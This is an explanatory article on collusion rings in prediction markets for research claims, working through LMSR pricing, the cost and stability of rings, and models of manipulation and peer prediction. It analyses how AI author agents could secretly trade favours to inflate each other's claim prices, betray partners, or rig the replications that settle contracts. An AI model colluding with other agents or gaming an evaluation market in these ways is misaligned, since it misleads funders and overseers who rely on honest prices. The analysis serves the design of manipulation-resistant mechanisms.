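# Collusion rings in markets for research claims: authors who bid up each other's prices

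## Markets for research claims and what a collusion ring does in them

A market for research claims is a prediction market in which traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if a later test confirms a stated claim, and nothing if the test fails. The price serves as an estimate of the claim's chance of holding up. Researchers have run such markets for more than a decade, mostly to forecast which published social science experiments will replicate, meaning that a repeat of the study on new data finds the same effect. Newer proposals would use the prices to direct money and laboratory time towards claims made by AI systems.

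An author agent is an AI system that produces research claims, earns rewards for them and may also trade in the market. Each author agent has an incentive to get its own claims priced high, and author agents can help each other do this. A collusion ring is a group of authors who support each other's claims in exchange for favours rather than because they believe the claims. No known study has observed such a ring in a live market for research claims. The evidence comes from theory, experiments and rings in similar settings, and we can apply some of it to these markets more confidently than the rest.

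### Contract, price and settlement

*Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson, 1990) imagines a bank that takes $10 and issues two coupons, one worth $10 if it rains on Monday and one worth $10 if it does not. Exactly one of them will pay, so the bank runs no risk. Holders can sell either coupon to anyone. If the rain coupon trades at $3.20, the market price implies a 32% chance of rain. Anyone who thinks rain is more likely than that expects to profit by buying, which pushes the price up, and sceptics push it down by selling. The basic contract on a research claim works the same way, with a coupon that pays if, for example, an independent laboratory reproduces an effect.

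Settlement is the event that decides whether the contract pays. It costs almost nothing for a contract on rain, but a research claim may need a new experiment or a panel of paid judges, and many claims will never get either. A claim's settlement probability, s, is the chance that anyone ever tests it and pays out its contracts.

Hanson's audit lottery keeps s below one without undermining the bets. Suppose traders have only $10 in a market, the rules allow judges to take at most 10% of it, and the judge charges $5. The market then gambles its $10 on roughly a one-in-five chance of $50. If it wins, 10% of the pot covers the judge and the contracts are worth about five times as much as before. If it loses, all the contracts become worthless and nobody judges the claim. Here s is about one in five, and the larger payout makes up for the lower chance that the claim is judged.

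Buyers also need someone to sell to, and most research claims interest few people. Hanson's 1990 text already suggested that a sponsor could fund an automated market maker, a program that always stands ready to trade at a price it computes from its own stock of contracts. The version that later became standard, also Hanson's work, is the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). Take a claim with two contracts, "confirmed" and "not confirmed", each paying $1 if it comes true. Let y and n be the numbers of each that traders hold. In the form that Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, set out, the cost function and the price are:

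C(y, n) = b · ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

price of "confirmed" = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

A trader pays the amount by which the purchase raises C. The liquidity parameter b determines how much money it takes to move the price.

With b = 100 and no contracts sold, the price is 50 cents. A trader buys 50 "confirmed" contracts. C rises from 69.31 to 97.41, so the purchase costs $28.09, about 56 cents a contract, and the price moves to 62 cents. If the claim holds up, the trader collects $50, for a profit of $21.91. If it fails, the trader loses the $28.09. A trader who privately thinks the claim has a 50% chance of holding up therefore expects to lose about $3.09 by moving the price 12 cents. With b = 10, the same move would take only five contracts, costing $2.81.

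Chen and Vaughan also give a shorter form of the result, in which a trader who moves the price from p to p′ earns b · ln(p′/p) if the claim holds up. In a market with two outcomes that opens at even odds, the sponsor can lose at most b · ln 2, or $69.31 here. That cap makes the LMSR attractive to anyone who wants to open thousands of small markets on a known budget.

### Why anyone would pay for research this way

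Hanson complained that academic life rewards people for telling a good story rather than for being right. Publications, grants and tenure depend on what other insiders think today, whatever happens to the idea later. He called his alternative "idea futures" and dates it to the autumn of 1988 in *Idea Futures* (Hanson, 1996). *Social Epistemology* published the argument in 1995 as *Could gambling save science*.

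Betting markets suit slow research because a trader can get paid before settlement. In one of Hanson's invented cases, a foundation wants to know the mass of the neutrino and subsidises a betting market on the question instead of choosing a laboratory. A laboratory spends $300,000 on a measurement and finds that the chance of a high mass is at most 0.1%, while the market price implies 4%. It keeps quiet, bets against a high mass until the price reaches 2.5%, publishes, and spends some months persuading people that the experiment was sound. When the price has fallen to 0.7%, it starts to sell, and it ends up with $400,000 from the information.

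Rewarding traders based on the price before settlement is also a weakness, because the reward goes to whoever can move the price, and evidence is only one way of doing that. Hanson saw that the problem is worse for questions that take a long time to settle, because someone could push a price and hold it there, hoping that opponents would tire and sell at a loss.

Hanson also considered traders who gain something from the price besides trading profit, which for an author agent might be funding, computing time or reputation. His example is a food company that wants to bury evidence against peanut butter by betting the odds down. He expected this to fail because the company's own employees would know it was bluffing and could bet against it anonymously, and professional speculators would follow. That answer depends on informed people outside the scheme having money to bet. Hanson came close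 to conceding the point in a related case, in which a trader uses private trades to push a price out of line and then public trades to bring it back, so that the public record looks brilliant. He compared this to dropping a wad of money in a park for a friend to pick up an hour later. In a crowded park, somebody else finds it first. But he allowed that the trick becomes more serious where everyone accepts that only one trader knows anything about the question. A market on a freshly generated claim, which hardly anyone has read, closely resembles that situation.

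### Human traders, then artificial ones

The first large test on real studies came in 2015, when Dreber and colleagues ran markets on 44 psychology studies that the Reproducibility Project: Psychology was repeating (*Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*). The prices predicted the outcomes well and beat a survey of the same traders. A Harvard press release, *Prediction markets can help identify research results* (2015), put the accuracy at 70%. Later projects gave similar figures. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled four forecasting projects covering 103 findings and concluded that markets and surveys can both draw out what researchers know about replicability. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, a paper on markets for a US defence research programme, reports that across the pooled projects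 markets were right 73% of the time and surveys 66%, counting any price above 50 as a forecast of success.

In all of these projects the organisers had chosen in advance which studies to test. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) instead used market prices to select most of the studies in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. They gave 162 social scientists $50 each to trade on 41 online experiments, and announced that they would replicate the 12 with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the remaining 17. Ten of the top 12 replicated (83%), compared with four of the bottom 12 (33%).

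The two random picks gave traders a reason to price mid-priced studies accurately, since contracts on those studies could otherwise never have paid. Each such study had a 2-in-17 chance of being tested, and the organisers multiplied payoffs by the inverse of that chance, 8.5, as in an audit lottery. The sample was small, and the authors call their evidence on accuracy suggestive. A plain survey did almost as well as the market: its forecasts correlated with the outcomes at 0.48, against 0.51 for the market prices. Anyone who only wants a forecast can therefore run a poll, and the stronger argument for a market is that it also pays people.

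In early machine learning work on artificial traders, each agent was little more than a budget and a betting rule, and training shifted money towards the agents that predicted well. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, put agents of this family into a market with people. Their agents are trained algorithms, not language models. Each represents one of the 402 past replications in the training set. If a new paper resembles that past study closely enough on 41 measured features, the agent buys "will replicate" or "will not replicate" contracts depending on how the past study turned out. In April 2023, 97 researchers took part in markets on 30 claims, five from each of six fields. They had $25 to trade on each claim, and the LMSR markets stayed open for 12 hours. The table gives the mean absolute error, which is the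 average distance between the final price and the outcome (1 for a successful replication, 0 for a failed one), rounded to two decimal places.

| Field | Agents only | People and agents | People only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Sociology | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Psychology | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Marketing | 0.43 | 0.49 | no market |
| Political science | 0.48 | 0.39 | no market |
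| Education | 0.46 | 0.49 | no market |

Chakravorti and colleagues read this as support for mixed markets, but the support is weak. Quoting 50 cents on every claim would score exactly 0.5, and most of these figures are not far below that. The agents-only markets closed between 61 and 76 cents on all 30 claims, so in effect they forecast success every time. They were right on 17 claims, and the mixed markets were right on 16.

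How these experiments paid people matters more for the question of rings. Traders earned money from their trades, and no one could earn a bonus for a high price. The limited accuracy record of replication markets therefore comes from conditions in which a ring had nothing to gain.

### Google DeepMind's idea market

A proposal from September 2026 would change those conditions. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind note that AI systems can produce hypotheses at close to zero cost, but laboratories, patients and growing seasons remain scarce. To choose which of perhaps millions of untested ideas deserve an experiment, they suggest a market with four stages.

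1. Anchoring. The agent that had the idea records a digital fingerprint of its prompt, its context and its experimental plan on a ledger that nobody can alter, which proves who came first.
2. Evaluation before the experiment. Independent AI critics stake computing credits or tokens on whether the idea is sound and feasible, in what the authors call a synthetic prediction market. The result is a price for the idea, adjusted for risk.
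3. Brokerage and trade. A tradeable token carries the intellectual property rights, and laboratories that can run the experiment buy all or part of it.
4. Payout on validation. If the experiment succeeds, a contract written in software sends royalties to the originating agent at once.

This design has not been tried. The paper says that pricing ideas in advance suits research with quick prototypes and clear payoffs, but poorly suits exploratory work whose impact may take decades. For exploratory work, it proposes adding funding later, once people can see what proved valuable.

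The price in this design forecasts results and also helps direct scarce resources. An idea with a high price is more likely to reach a laboratory and earn its royalty, so the design deliberately adds a reward from outside the market. It therefore depends heavily on the evaluation stage being independent.

In discussing manipulation, Tomašev and colleagues warn mainly about Sybil attacks, in which one party creates many agents under disguised identities. Acting together, these agents could inflate the priority of ideas on the market. As defenses, the paper lists strict verification of the institutions behind the agents, stakes that a trader can lose, influence weighted by reputation, and automatic monitoring for collusion. Tomašev and colleagues would also like agents to have persistent identities, but treat this as an open research problem because an agent can copy itself, spawn sub-agents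 or rewrite its own scaffolding.

They define collusion more broadly, as secret cooperation among some agents for their own gain at the expense of the other agents or the rules. They work through only one case between separate parties, in which the agent behind a claim and the agent replicating it could agree to pass a false result and split the money held back for the check. Their remedy is to draw checkers at random, hide whose claim they are checking, and have them commit to a verdict before seeing anyone else's. Offenders would lose their reputation, their permissions and their institution's stake. They expect these measures to make collusion highly unlikely and unprofitable, but they do not work out the payoffs. They also do not discuss a group of separately owned author agents who bid up each other's ideas in the evaluation stage.

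### What counts as a ring, and why authors would need one

Suppose author A buys contracts on B's claim and B buys contracts on A's. They are a ring if they traded as an exchange of favors, but not if each would have bought at the same price with nothing offered in return. Laboratories that share a method, for example, often have good grounds to trust each other's results, and their trades carry real information. Detection is hard because the trading record alone may look identical in both cases.

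An author can buy contracts on its own claim without a partner or any exchange of favours. The purchase may even be useful, since the author often knows more about the work than anyone else. Hanson's neutrino laboratory earned all its income this way. With Sybil identities, one party owns all the accounts and the money in them, so no account can betray another. A check of account ownership can, in principle, expose the scheme. Members of a collusion ring are distinct parties with separate money. They pass every identity check, and any of them could accept a favour and fail to return it.

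Few authors would bother with partners if they could buy their own claims openly and without limit. But a market can ban authors from trading on their own claims and set a position limit, a cap on how many contracts one trader may hold. These rules give authors a reason to collude. Suppose the LMSR market described earlier, with b = 100 and a price of 50 cents, has a cap of ten contracts per trader on each claim. An author who broke the ban and bought up to the cap alone would move the price to 52.5 cents. If six authors form a ring and each buys ten contracts on every other member's claim, traders buy 50 contracts on each claim and its price rises to 62 cents. The ring makes thirty trades in total, all within the rules.

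An outsider may also mistake purchases by a ring's five members for five independent judgements. Some of the human traders Chakravorti and colleagues surveyed said they had studied price trends before buying, so a ring's purchases could plausibly draw in other people's money, though nobody has measured this for research claims. Whether the higher price is worth what the ring pays for it depends on the size of the outside reward and how often claims reach settlement.

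Such a ring most closely resembles citation cartels, whose members agree to cite each other, and review rings, whose members arrange favourable reviews of each other's papers. In both, members trade support that outsiders take for independent judgement, and they need partners because a rule or custom keeps them from praising their own work. A member who cites a paper loses nothing if it turns out to be wrong, but one who buys a contract on a wrong claim can lose the whole stake. Sceptics can also profit by betting against an overpriced claim, whereas they cannot bet against an inflated citation count. But the buyer loses money only when the contract settles. If the market refunds contracts on claims that nobody tests, a member who bids up an untested claim loses about as little as one who cites it.

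## When supporting each other's prices pays

A ring member who buys contracts on a partner's overpriced claim expects to lose money. The ring still benefits if its authors gain more from the higher price, in funding or computing time, than its buyers lose in the market. In an LMSR market, anyone can calculate that loss exactly.

### What the ring loses in the market

Suppose several ring members trade on one claim in turn, moving the price from p₀ to p₁, then to p₂, and finally to p. If the claim holds up, the first member earns b · ln(p₁/p₀), the second earns b · ln(p₂/p₁), and so on. The intermediate prices cancel in the sum, so the ring as a whole earns b · ln(p/p₀). If the claim fails, they cancel in the same way, and the ring earns b · ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)).

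*Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) explains that each trader collects a score for the price she sets and compensates the previous trader for the price she replaces. If both traders belong to the same ring, the compensation stays in the ring. *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (Conitzer, 2009) notes that these payments also cancel across the whole market, so the sponsor's total bill depends only on the opening and closing prices. Ring members can therefore trade among themselves repeatedly at no joint cost, provided that the market charges no fees and no outsider trades in between.

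Now let q be the ring's honest belief that the claim will hold up. If the ring finds the price at q and leaves it at p, its expected result is:

q · b · ln(p/q) + (1 − q) · b · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) = −b · KL(q‖p)

KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is how much worse a forecast of p scores on average than a forecast of q, on a logarithmic scale, when q is the true chance. It is zero when p and q are equal, grows as they move apart, and has no upper limit as p approaches 1. Multiplying it by b converts it to money.

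In a hypothetical example, the liquidity parameter is b = 100, and the ring believes a claim has a 30% chance of being confirmed. To raise the price from 30 to 80 cents, it has to buy about 223 "confirmed" contracts, which cost 125 credits. Each contract pays one credit if the claim is confirmed, so the ring expects to get back 67 credits and lose about 58.

The market may open at a price that differs from the ring's honest belief. If a new claim opens at 50 cents, pushing the price to 80 cents costs the ring only 50 credits in expectation. But the ring could have expected to earn about 8 credits by betting the price down to 30 cents, so it is still 58 credits worse off than if it had traded honestly.

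Members do not share this loss equally. If five partners each buy a fifth of the contracts in turn, the first expects to lose about 2 credits, while the last, who buys near the highest price, expects to lose about 21. To keep its late buyers, a ring has to rotate the order or compensate them in some other way.

All of this assumes that the claim reaches settlement. If testers check only one claim in ten and the market refunds all trades on the rest, the expected loss falls from 58 credits to 5.8. The ring still needs 125 credits to make the purchase, but it usually gets them back. In Hanson's audit lottery, the expected loss would stay at 58, because contracts on untested claims become worthless instead of being refunded, and the others pay out more.

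### The best inflated price

Suppose the outside reward is 20 credits per unit of price. Raising the price from 0.3 to 0.8 then earns the author 10 credits. If one claim in ten is settled, the ring pays 5.8 credits to get them. It profits as long as the settlement probability s is below about 17%.

The ring can do better with a price other than 0.8. The table shows the results at other prices, again starting from an honest belief of 0.3. All amounts are in credits.

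| Price after the push | Outside reward gained | Expected loss, s = 1 | Net result, s = 1 | Net result, s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1.0 | 0.6 | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| 0.50 | 4.0 | 8.2 | −4.2 | +3.2 |
| 0.71 | 8.2 | 35.8 | −27.6 | +4.6 |
| 0.80 | 10.0 | 58.3 | −48.3 | +4.2 |
| 0.90 | 12.0 | 103.3 | −91.3 | +1.7 |
| 0.95 | 13.0 | 150.2 | −137.2 | −2.0 |

To find the best price exactly, write R for the reward per unit of price. The ring maximises R · (p − q) − s · b · KL(q‖p). It should keep buying until one more step up in price costs as much as it brings in. Chen, Gao and colleagues, in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, give the slope of the KL loss as (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), so the best price satisfies:

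R = s · b · (p − q)/(p(1 − p))

With R = 20 and b = 100, the solution is about 0.71 when s = 0.1 and about 0.35 when s = 1. The solution depends only on the ratio of R to s · b, so doubling the market's liquidity (b) deters a ring as much as doubling the share of claims that someone tests (s).

Even with every claim settled, the ring's best price is above the honest price of 0.3. For small pushes, the loss grows with the square of the distance from the honest price, so a push half as large loses about a quarter as much. The reward grows roughly in proportion to the push, so a small enough push gains more than it loses. More liquidity and more testing shrink the inflation, but no finite amount removes it as long as the reward rises smoothly with price.

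Many funders would use a cut-off instead. Suppose every claim that closes at 60 cents or more gets a grant worth 10 credits. A ring then has no reason to bid up a claim that already trades above 60 cents, or to push any other claim past 60. If every claim is settled, pushing a claim up to 60 cents pays only if its honest chance is above about 38%. At s = 0.1, it pays for every claim below the cut-off. Even pushing a claim that the ring knows to be false costs it just 9.2 credits, including the profit it forgoes by not betting against the claim. A cut-off thus stops the ring from inflating every price a little and concentrates its effort on claims that would otherwise miss the grant.

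Companies have used such rules. Chen and colleagues describe the Imagination Markets that GE Energy piloted in 2005 and 2006. Employees traded on new technology ideas, and the ideas with the highest average price over the last five days received research funding. The cut-off depended on the prices of rival ideas, so pushing up one idea's price could take funding from another. Because prices were averaged over five days, a manipulator had to keep a price high rather than raise it once at the close.

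An inflated price is harder to hold up when outsiders trade. An outsider who, like the ring, gives the claim a 30% chance of being confirmed and finds the price at 80 cents can buy about 223 "not confirmed" contracts for 98 credits. If the claim is sure to reach settlement, she expects to collect 156 credits, for a profit of 58, which equals the ring's expected loss. Her trade also brings the price back to 30 cents and eliminates the outside reward. The ring has to pay the same amount again to restore that reward.

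With one claim in ten settled, each push costs 5.8 credits, so a ring that has to push twice spends 11.7 credits to gain 10. If the ring won't push again, a 42% chance of a correction before the market closes is enough to make the first push unprofitable. A ring may still push again after a correction, because the first 5.8 credits are already spent and another 5.8 could still gain it 10.

However, a low settlement probability also gives sceptics less reason to trade. At s = 0.1, the outsider ties up 98 credits for an expected profit of 5.8. If checking the claim takes time or computing worth more than that to her, she will leave it alone. So outsiders gain the least from correcting the prices of the untested claims that are cheapest to inflate.

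### Whether members keep their side of the bargain

So far we have treated the ring as a single trader with shared funds. But one member pays to raise the price and another collects the reward, so each has a reason to accept support without giving any.

Let c be a member's cost of giving support in one round and v the benefit of receiving it. A member who cooperates nets v − c each round. One who takes support without returning it gets v once and then nothing, assuming that the partners notice and exclude it for good. Let δ be the weight a member puts on the next round compared with this one, which includes the chance that there will be a next round. Cooperating is worth (v − c)/(1 − δ) in total, and cheating is worth v. Cooperation is at least as good when:

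δ ≥ c/v

When one claim in ten is settled, pushing the price to 0.8 makes c 5.8 and v 10, so members must weight the next round by at least 0.58. At a price of 0.71, c is 3.6 and v is 8.2, so a weight of 0.44 is enough. Moderate inflation is therefore easier to sustain as well as more profitable. If every claim is settled, the push to 0.8 costs a member 58 credits for a benefit of 10, so the ring cannot sustain that price however patient its members are.

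The condition also requires that nobody knows which round will be the last. If members knew, they would have nothing to gain from giving support in that round. Since they would expect no support in the last round, they would have no reason to give any in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

A market adds a temptation that a citation cartel lacks, because a member can bet against a partner's inflated claim. Let g be the expected profit from doing so. A cheat now gets v + g instead of v, and the condition becomes:

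δ ≥ (c + g)/(v + g)

This is always higher than c/v if g is positive and the ring is profitable. Suppose each author in a ring of six buys about 45 contracts on each of the other five claims. If one member doesn't buy, the other buyers still push each partner's claim to about 72 cents, and the cheat then bets all five down to 30 cents. With one claim in ten settled, these bets earn the cheat 3.8 credits a claim, or about 19 in total, and the required weight rises from 0.58 to 0.86.

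Position limits force authors to recruit partners, but they also protect the ring by limiting how much those partners can take by cheating. If nobody may hold more than 45 contracts on a claim, a cheat can earn only about 8 credits, and the required weight is 0.77. A ring of two doesn't have this problem, because the partner's price rises only if the would-be cheat pushes it up. But a ring of two is less effective than a ring of six at getting around a position limit.

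Anonymous trading also makes betrayal more attractive, because partners who see the price fall cannot tell whether a member or an honest sceptic sold. They must either punish some innocent members or let some betrayals go unpunished, and both make the exchange of support less valuable.

### Known and hidden outside rewards

These calculations leave out how other traders interpret the ring's purchases. None of the formal models discussed here has a group of authors trading favours across claims, so each applies only partly to rings. The model by Chen and colleagues comes closest on outside rewards.

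Their model has two traders, Alice and Bob, who each get private information about an event. Alice trades first in an LMSR market, Bob sees her trade and makes the last trade, and then the contract settles. Alice also receives an outside payoff that increases with the final price. Bob has no such payoff, but he knows about Alice's.

Chen and colleagues show that the market need not lose Alice's information when Bob has reason to distrust her, because she can spend money to prove that she is honest. Suppose, with b = 100, that good news would put her belief at 50% and bad news at 30%, and that convincing Bob she has good news is worth 10 credits to her either way. With bad news, pretending to believe 50% would cost her 8.2 credits in the market, less than the 10 she would gain, so Bob cannot trust a price of 50 cents. But faking a price just above 52 cents would cost her more than 10 credits.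 With good news, moving the price to about 52 cents instead of 50 costs her only a tenth of a credit. Bob sees the higher price, correctly infers good news, and sets the final price that all the information supports.

This is a separating equilibrium, meaning that Alice's trades differ with her information and neither trader can do better by changing strategy. The model has one exactly when the highest price Alice would post with good news is at least as high as the highest she would post with bad news. This condition always holds if the two traders' information is independent. If their information is dependent, the condition can fail, and then some information is inevitably lost.

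Even when the condition holds, there may also be equilibria in which Alice sometimes or always posts the same price whatever her news, so Bob learns less from it. Chen and colleagues argue that the informative equilibria are more plausible, for two reasons. If a trade could only hurt Alice when her news is bad, Bob should not suspect her of making it with bad news. Informative equilibria also give the two traders the largest combined payoff if each further rise in price is worth at least as much to Alice as the last.

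The positive result can fail when Bob is unsure whether Alice has an outside payoff, even if he knows the exact probability that she does. If she has bad news and an outside payoff, she can act as if she had good news and no outside payoff. When the payoff is large enough for her to want to do this, no equilibrium reveals all her information.

Rings look much more like this second case. Everyone may know that an author gains from a high price on its own claim, but the buyers in a ring are other authors, who are rewarded later with support for their own claims. A trader who sees an author agent buy a stranger's claim cannot tell whether the purchase reflects an honest opinion or returns a favour. If that analogy holds, secrecy does more damage to the price than the outside reward itself.

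The optimistic half of the result also depends on Bob trading last. Chen and colleagues extend it to several later traders without outside payoffs, each of whom trades once. The model doesn't cover a ring that can return just before the close and push the price again. It also doesn't cover a market in which most claims never settle, because overshooting proves nothing if it loses the trader no money.

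In *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Huang and Shoham consider a manipulator who wants only to raise the price and does not care about trading losses. This trader picks one of the most favourable signals at random and pretends to have it. This case is the limit of the formula for the best price as s falls towards zero, so it describes a ring trading on claims that almost nobody will ever test.

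### Using one market to profit in another

A trader can also have a reason to distort a price without being paid by anyone outside the market. Dimitrov and Sami studied a trader with a stake in two markets on related events. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Moller (2010) describe the model in *Composition of Markets with Conflicting Incentives*, their lecture slides on Dimitrov and Sami's paper. Alice trades in the first market while Bob watches, then Bob trades in the second market before Alice does. If her first trade reveals what she knows, Bob uses that information in the second market and leaves her little to earn.

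In an example from the slides, the second market has four equally likely outcomes. Alice's information rules out two of them, and Bob's rules out a different pair, so together they know the answer. If Bob trades without knowing Alice's information, he raises the price of the right outcome from 25 to 50 cents, and Alice then raises it to a dollar. If she has already revealed her information in the first market, Bob raises the price to a dollar himself and she earns nothing there. When the second market matters enough compared with the first, Alice has no truthful equilibrium strategy.

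Dimitrov and Sami define a limiting ratio, the largest ratio of second-market stakes to first-market stakes at which Alice still prefers to be truthful. The ratio is infinite for some combinations of events, and in those cases she never gains by hiding anything. They also show that Alice's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium, and so is Bob's, which makes the payoffs easier to predict than in Chen and colleagues' model.

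In LMSR markets the stakes correspond to the liquidity parameter, so a trader can distort a thin market at little cost in order to earn more in a deep one. An author agent that discovers a flaw in a widely used method might stay quiet in a small market on one claim, or even push the price the wrong way, and then trade on the discovery in a large market on another claim. The theory gives no reason to expect outsiders to be fooled on average, because Bob understands Alice's motives and discounts her trade. The harm is that he learns less from her trade.

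This problem arises even in a single market if one trader gets two turns. In an example from Ban, every signal is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same unknown amount, so anyone who sees one of each can average them to get the exact answer. An expert gets a signal on Sunday, the public gets one on Monday, and the expert gets another on Tuesday. If he reveals his first signal, the public has a 50% chance of knowing the answer on Monday. If he keeps it to himself, he has a 75% chance of announcing the answer on Tuesday. Under the logarithmic rule, he should not tell the truth on Sunday.

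Ban also examined normally distributed signals and found that, with the logarithmic rule, traders report truthfully and promptly when their signals are weakly correlated, but not when the correlation is strong, whether positive or negative. Author agents built on the same model may well have strongly correlated evidence, though no one has tested that in a market for research claims.

### Traders who can influence the test

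So far the traders have been able to affect only the price, not the outcome. In research that limit is sometimes doubtful, because an author may supply the materials for a replication, and a ring member may even help to run it. Di, Dimitrov and He (2019) note that traders may act differently outside a market to raise their total reward, and give the example of employees who slack off at work.

Chakraborty and Das modelled the extreme case in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) and later, at greater length, in *Trading On A Rigged Game*. Alice and Bob each receive a private signal and may trade in turn. Both then vote 0 or 1, and the contract pays the average of the two votes. Alice always trades, but Bob stays out with a known probability, in which case he votes honestly.

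Once Alice has raised the price, she has every reason to vote 1. Bob can work this out and has two options. He can vote 1 as well, which makes the contract pay in full, and push the price all the way to a dollar. Or he can vote 0, which makes it pay 50 cents, and sell the price down to that level. In an LMSR market that opened at 50 cents, going along with Alice pays better as long as she left the price below 80 cents. If she is confident that Bob will trade, she moves the price to exactly 80 cents, and both vote 1 whatever their signals said. (If she expects a low vote, they do the reverse, with a price of 20 cents.)

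Alice and Bob together take all of the sponsor's maximum loss. Alice gets 68% and Bob gets 32%, or about 47 and 22 credits when b = 100. Other scoring rules divide the money less equally. Under the quadratic rule, which scores forecasts by their squared error, Alice gets 75%.

Alice and Bob play only once and never need to make an agreement. Bob goes along because Alice has left him enough profit to make cooperating worthwhile. So traders who control the test don't need the patience that a favour-trading ring requires. They also don't need an outside reward, because the sponsor's subsidy pays for everything.

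The final price is also perfectly accurate, since it is a dollar and the contract pays a dollar. An organiser who judged this market by how well its prices matched outcomes would find nothing wrong, even though neither the price nor the outcome reflects what the traders knew.

Informative prices replace collusion only when Bob is very likely to stay out of the market. In one LMSR example, where Alice is almost completely unsure of Bob's signal, this happens once his chance of staying out reaches 83%. In another, where she is fairly sure of his signal, the chance must reach 96%. Above these thresholds, Alice trades on her estimate of what an honest Bob would vote, and her price can reveal her own signal.

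In this model, however, Alice and Bob control the whole outcome. Chakraborty and Das sketch an extension with additional voters who never trade and always vote honestly. Alice and Bob can then no longer fix the result on their own, and the price can reflect at least one of their signals. Traders would have far less influence still over a replication in an independent laboratory. The model therefore applies mainly to markets in which ring members can influence the test.

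### Forecasters who agree on a report

Chun and Shachter (2011), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, found another gain from cooperation that requires no outside reward. A sponsor pays each forecaster by a strictly proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster acting alone expects to earn most by reporting her true belief. Chun and Shachter show that two forecasters who disagree can profit without risk (arbitrage) by submitting the same compromise forecast, which raises their combined pay whatever happens.

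Suppose one forecaster thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening, another thinks it has an 80% chance, and the sponsor pays both by the logarithmic rule with b = 100. If both report 50%, they jointly receive about 45 credits more than if they had reported honestly, whether or not the event occurs. Their gain grows with their disagreement. Under the quadratic rule, this pair gains nine times as much from reporting 50% as a pair who believe 40% and 60%.

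In some schemes the forecasters' payments sum to zero, so the group's extra money comes from forecasters outside it, and a group containing everyone gains nothing. With many forecasters and equal stakes, the total gain is largest when the group holds half of the money wagered. The members need not know they belong to a group. An intermediary, such as a web portal, could collect their forecasts, submit the compromise instead, and pay each member what their own forecast would have earned. It would make a sure profit without knowing anything about the question. A company that ran many author agents could do the same with their forecasts.

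The result carries over to LMSR markets only if an outsider trades immediately before each member of the group and the outsiders' prices don't depend on what the members do. For example, suppose an outsider always returns the price to 50 cents. If one member bets it down to 20 cents and another later bets it up to 80, their opposing bets lose 45 credits in total whatever the outcome. They can avoid that loss by agreeing to leave the price alone. But if the second member trades straight after the first, the price in between cancels out of their combined payoff, so there is no such loss to avoid. Chun and Shachter call the conditions rather strong, and real outsiders would learn from the members' trades.

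A group that coordinates in this way reports a compromise, which hides its members' disagreement. The apparent consensus would mislead a sponsor who uses forecasts to judge how uncertain a claim is. It would not help an author who wants a high price, because the compromise does not systematically raise the price of anyone's claim.

Chun and Shachter left open whether any strictly proper payment rule could prevent this arbitrage, though they thought it unlikely. Freeman and colleagues later took up the question, and Neyman and Roughgarden showed in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* that some can. Such a rule prevents a group from guaranteeing itself a profit at the payer's expense, but a ring can still accept a loss on its forecasts in return for a larger reward elsewhere.

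Conitzer considered paying traders for information that improves a joint forecast. In his setup, they report their evidence directly, and the market computes the forecast from a shared model of how likely each state of the world is. He regards this as a theoretical starting point, since a practical market has no such model. In one version, every participant receives the same payment, based on how accurate the final forecast is. A participant who expects the others to be honest then does best by being honest too, even if she knows all their evidence. Ban points out that in a similar scheme, people with no information can join and collect the same payment, and nobody has a reason to report early.

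Equal payment makes inflating a price more expensive for a ring. If each of six members is paid on the scale of b = 100, the ring's expected loss from a final forecast of 80% instead of 30% is 350 credits rather than 58, because the higher forecast lowers all six members' expected payments.

To stop people from being paid for nothing, Conitzer proposes a second version, in which each participant receives the difference between the score of the full forecast and the score it would have had without her report. Reporting honestly is still the best strategy for someone acting alone among honest participants. Anyone who reports only what others have also reported receives zero. A ring member who submits false evidence alone can expect to lose money, but if two members submit the same false evidence, removing either report leaves the forecast unchanged, so neither loses money for distorting it.

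## Markets that settle on the traders' own reports

A ring loses money on an inflated price only when somebody tests the claim, and for some claims nobody ever will. A claim about what a past policy caused can't be checked against what would have happened without the policy, and a forecast for the next century won't settle in time to reward anyone. If every contract on such a claim ends in a refund, traders have no reason to study it.

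Peer prediction tries to encourage honest reports by paying people according to how their reports compare with other people's. It can work because good evidence tends to reach more than one person, so a reviewer who finds a study convincing has reason to expect that the next reviewer will too. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the first such scheme in 2005, and Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) have applied the idea to evaluating and training language models where strong supervision is unavailable.

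### Two reviewers and one claim

*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) gives an example about customers rating a plumber, and its numbers can be applied to a research claim. Two reviewers each start out 80% sure that the claim is sound. A reviewer finds favourable evidence 90% of the time if the claim is sound and 15% of the time if it is unsound. Each reviewer then reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed". If the reports differ, neither reviewer is paid. If they match, each reviewer earns $1.54 for "confirmed" or $2.62 for "not confirmed".

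If the other reviewer is honest, a reviewer with favourable evidence expects a report of "confirmed" to match the other's report 87% of the time. Reporting "confirmed" then earns $1.34 on average, against $0.34 for "not confirmed". With unfavourable evidence, "confirmed" earns $0.60 on average and "not confirmed" earns $1.60. Lying costs $1 on average in both cases, so honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that neither reviewer gains by lying while the other is honest.

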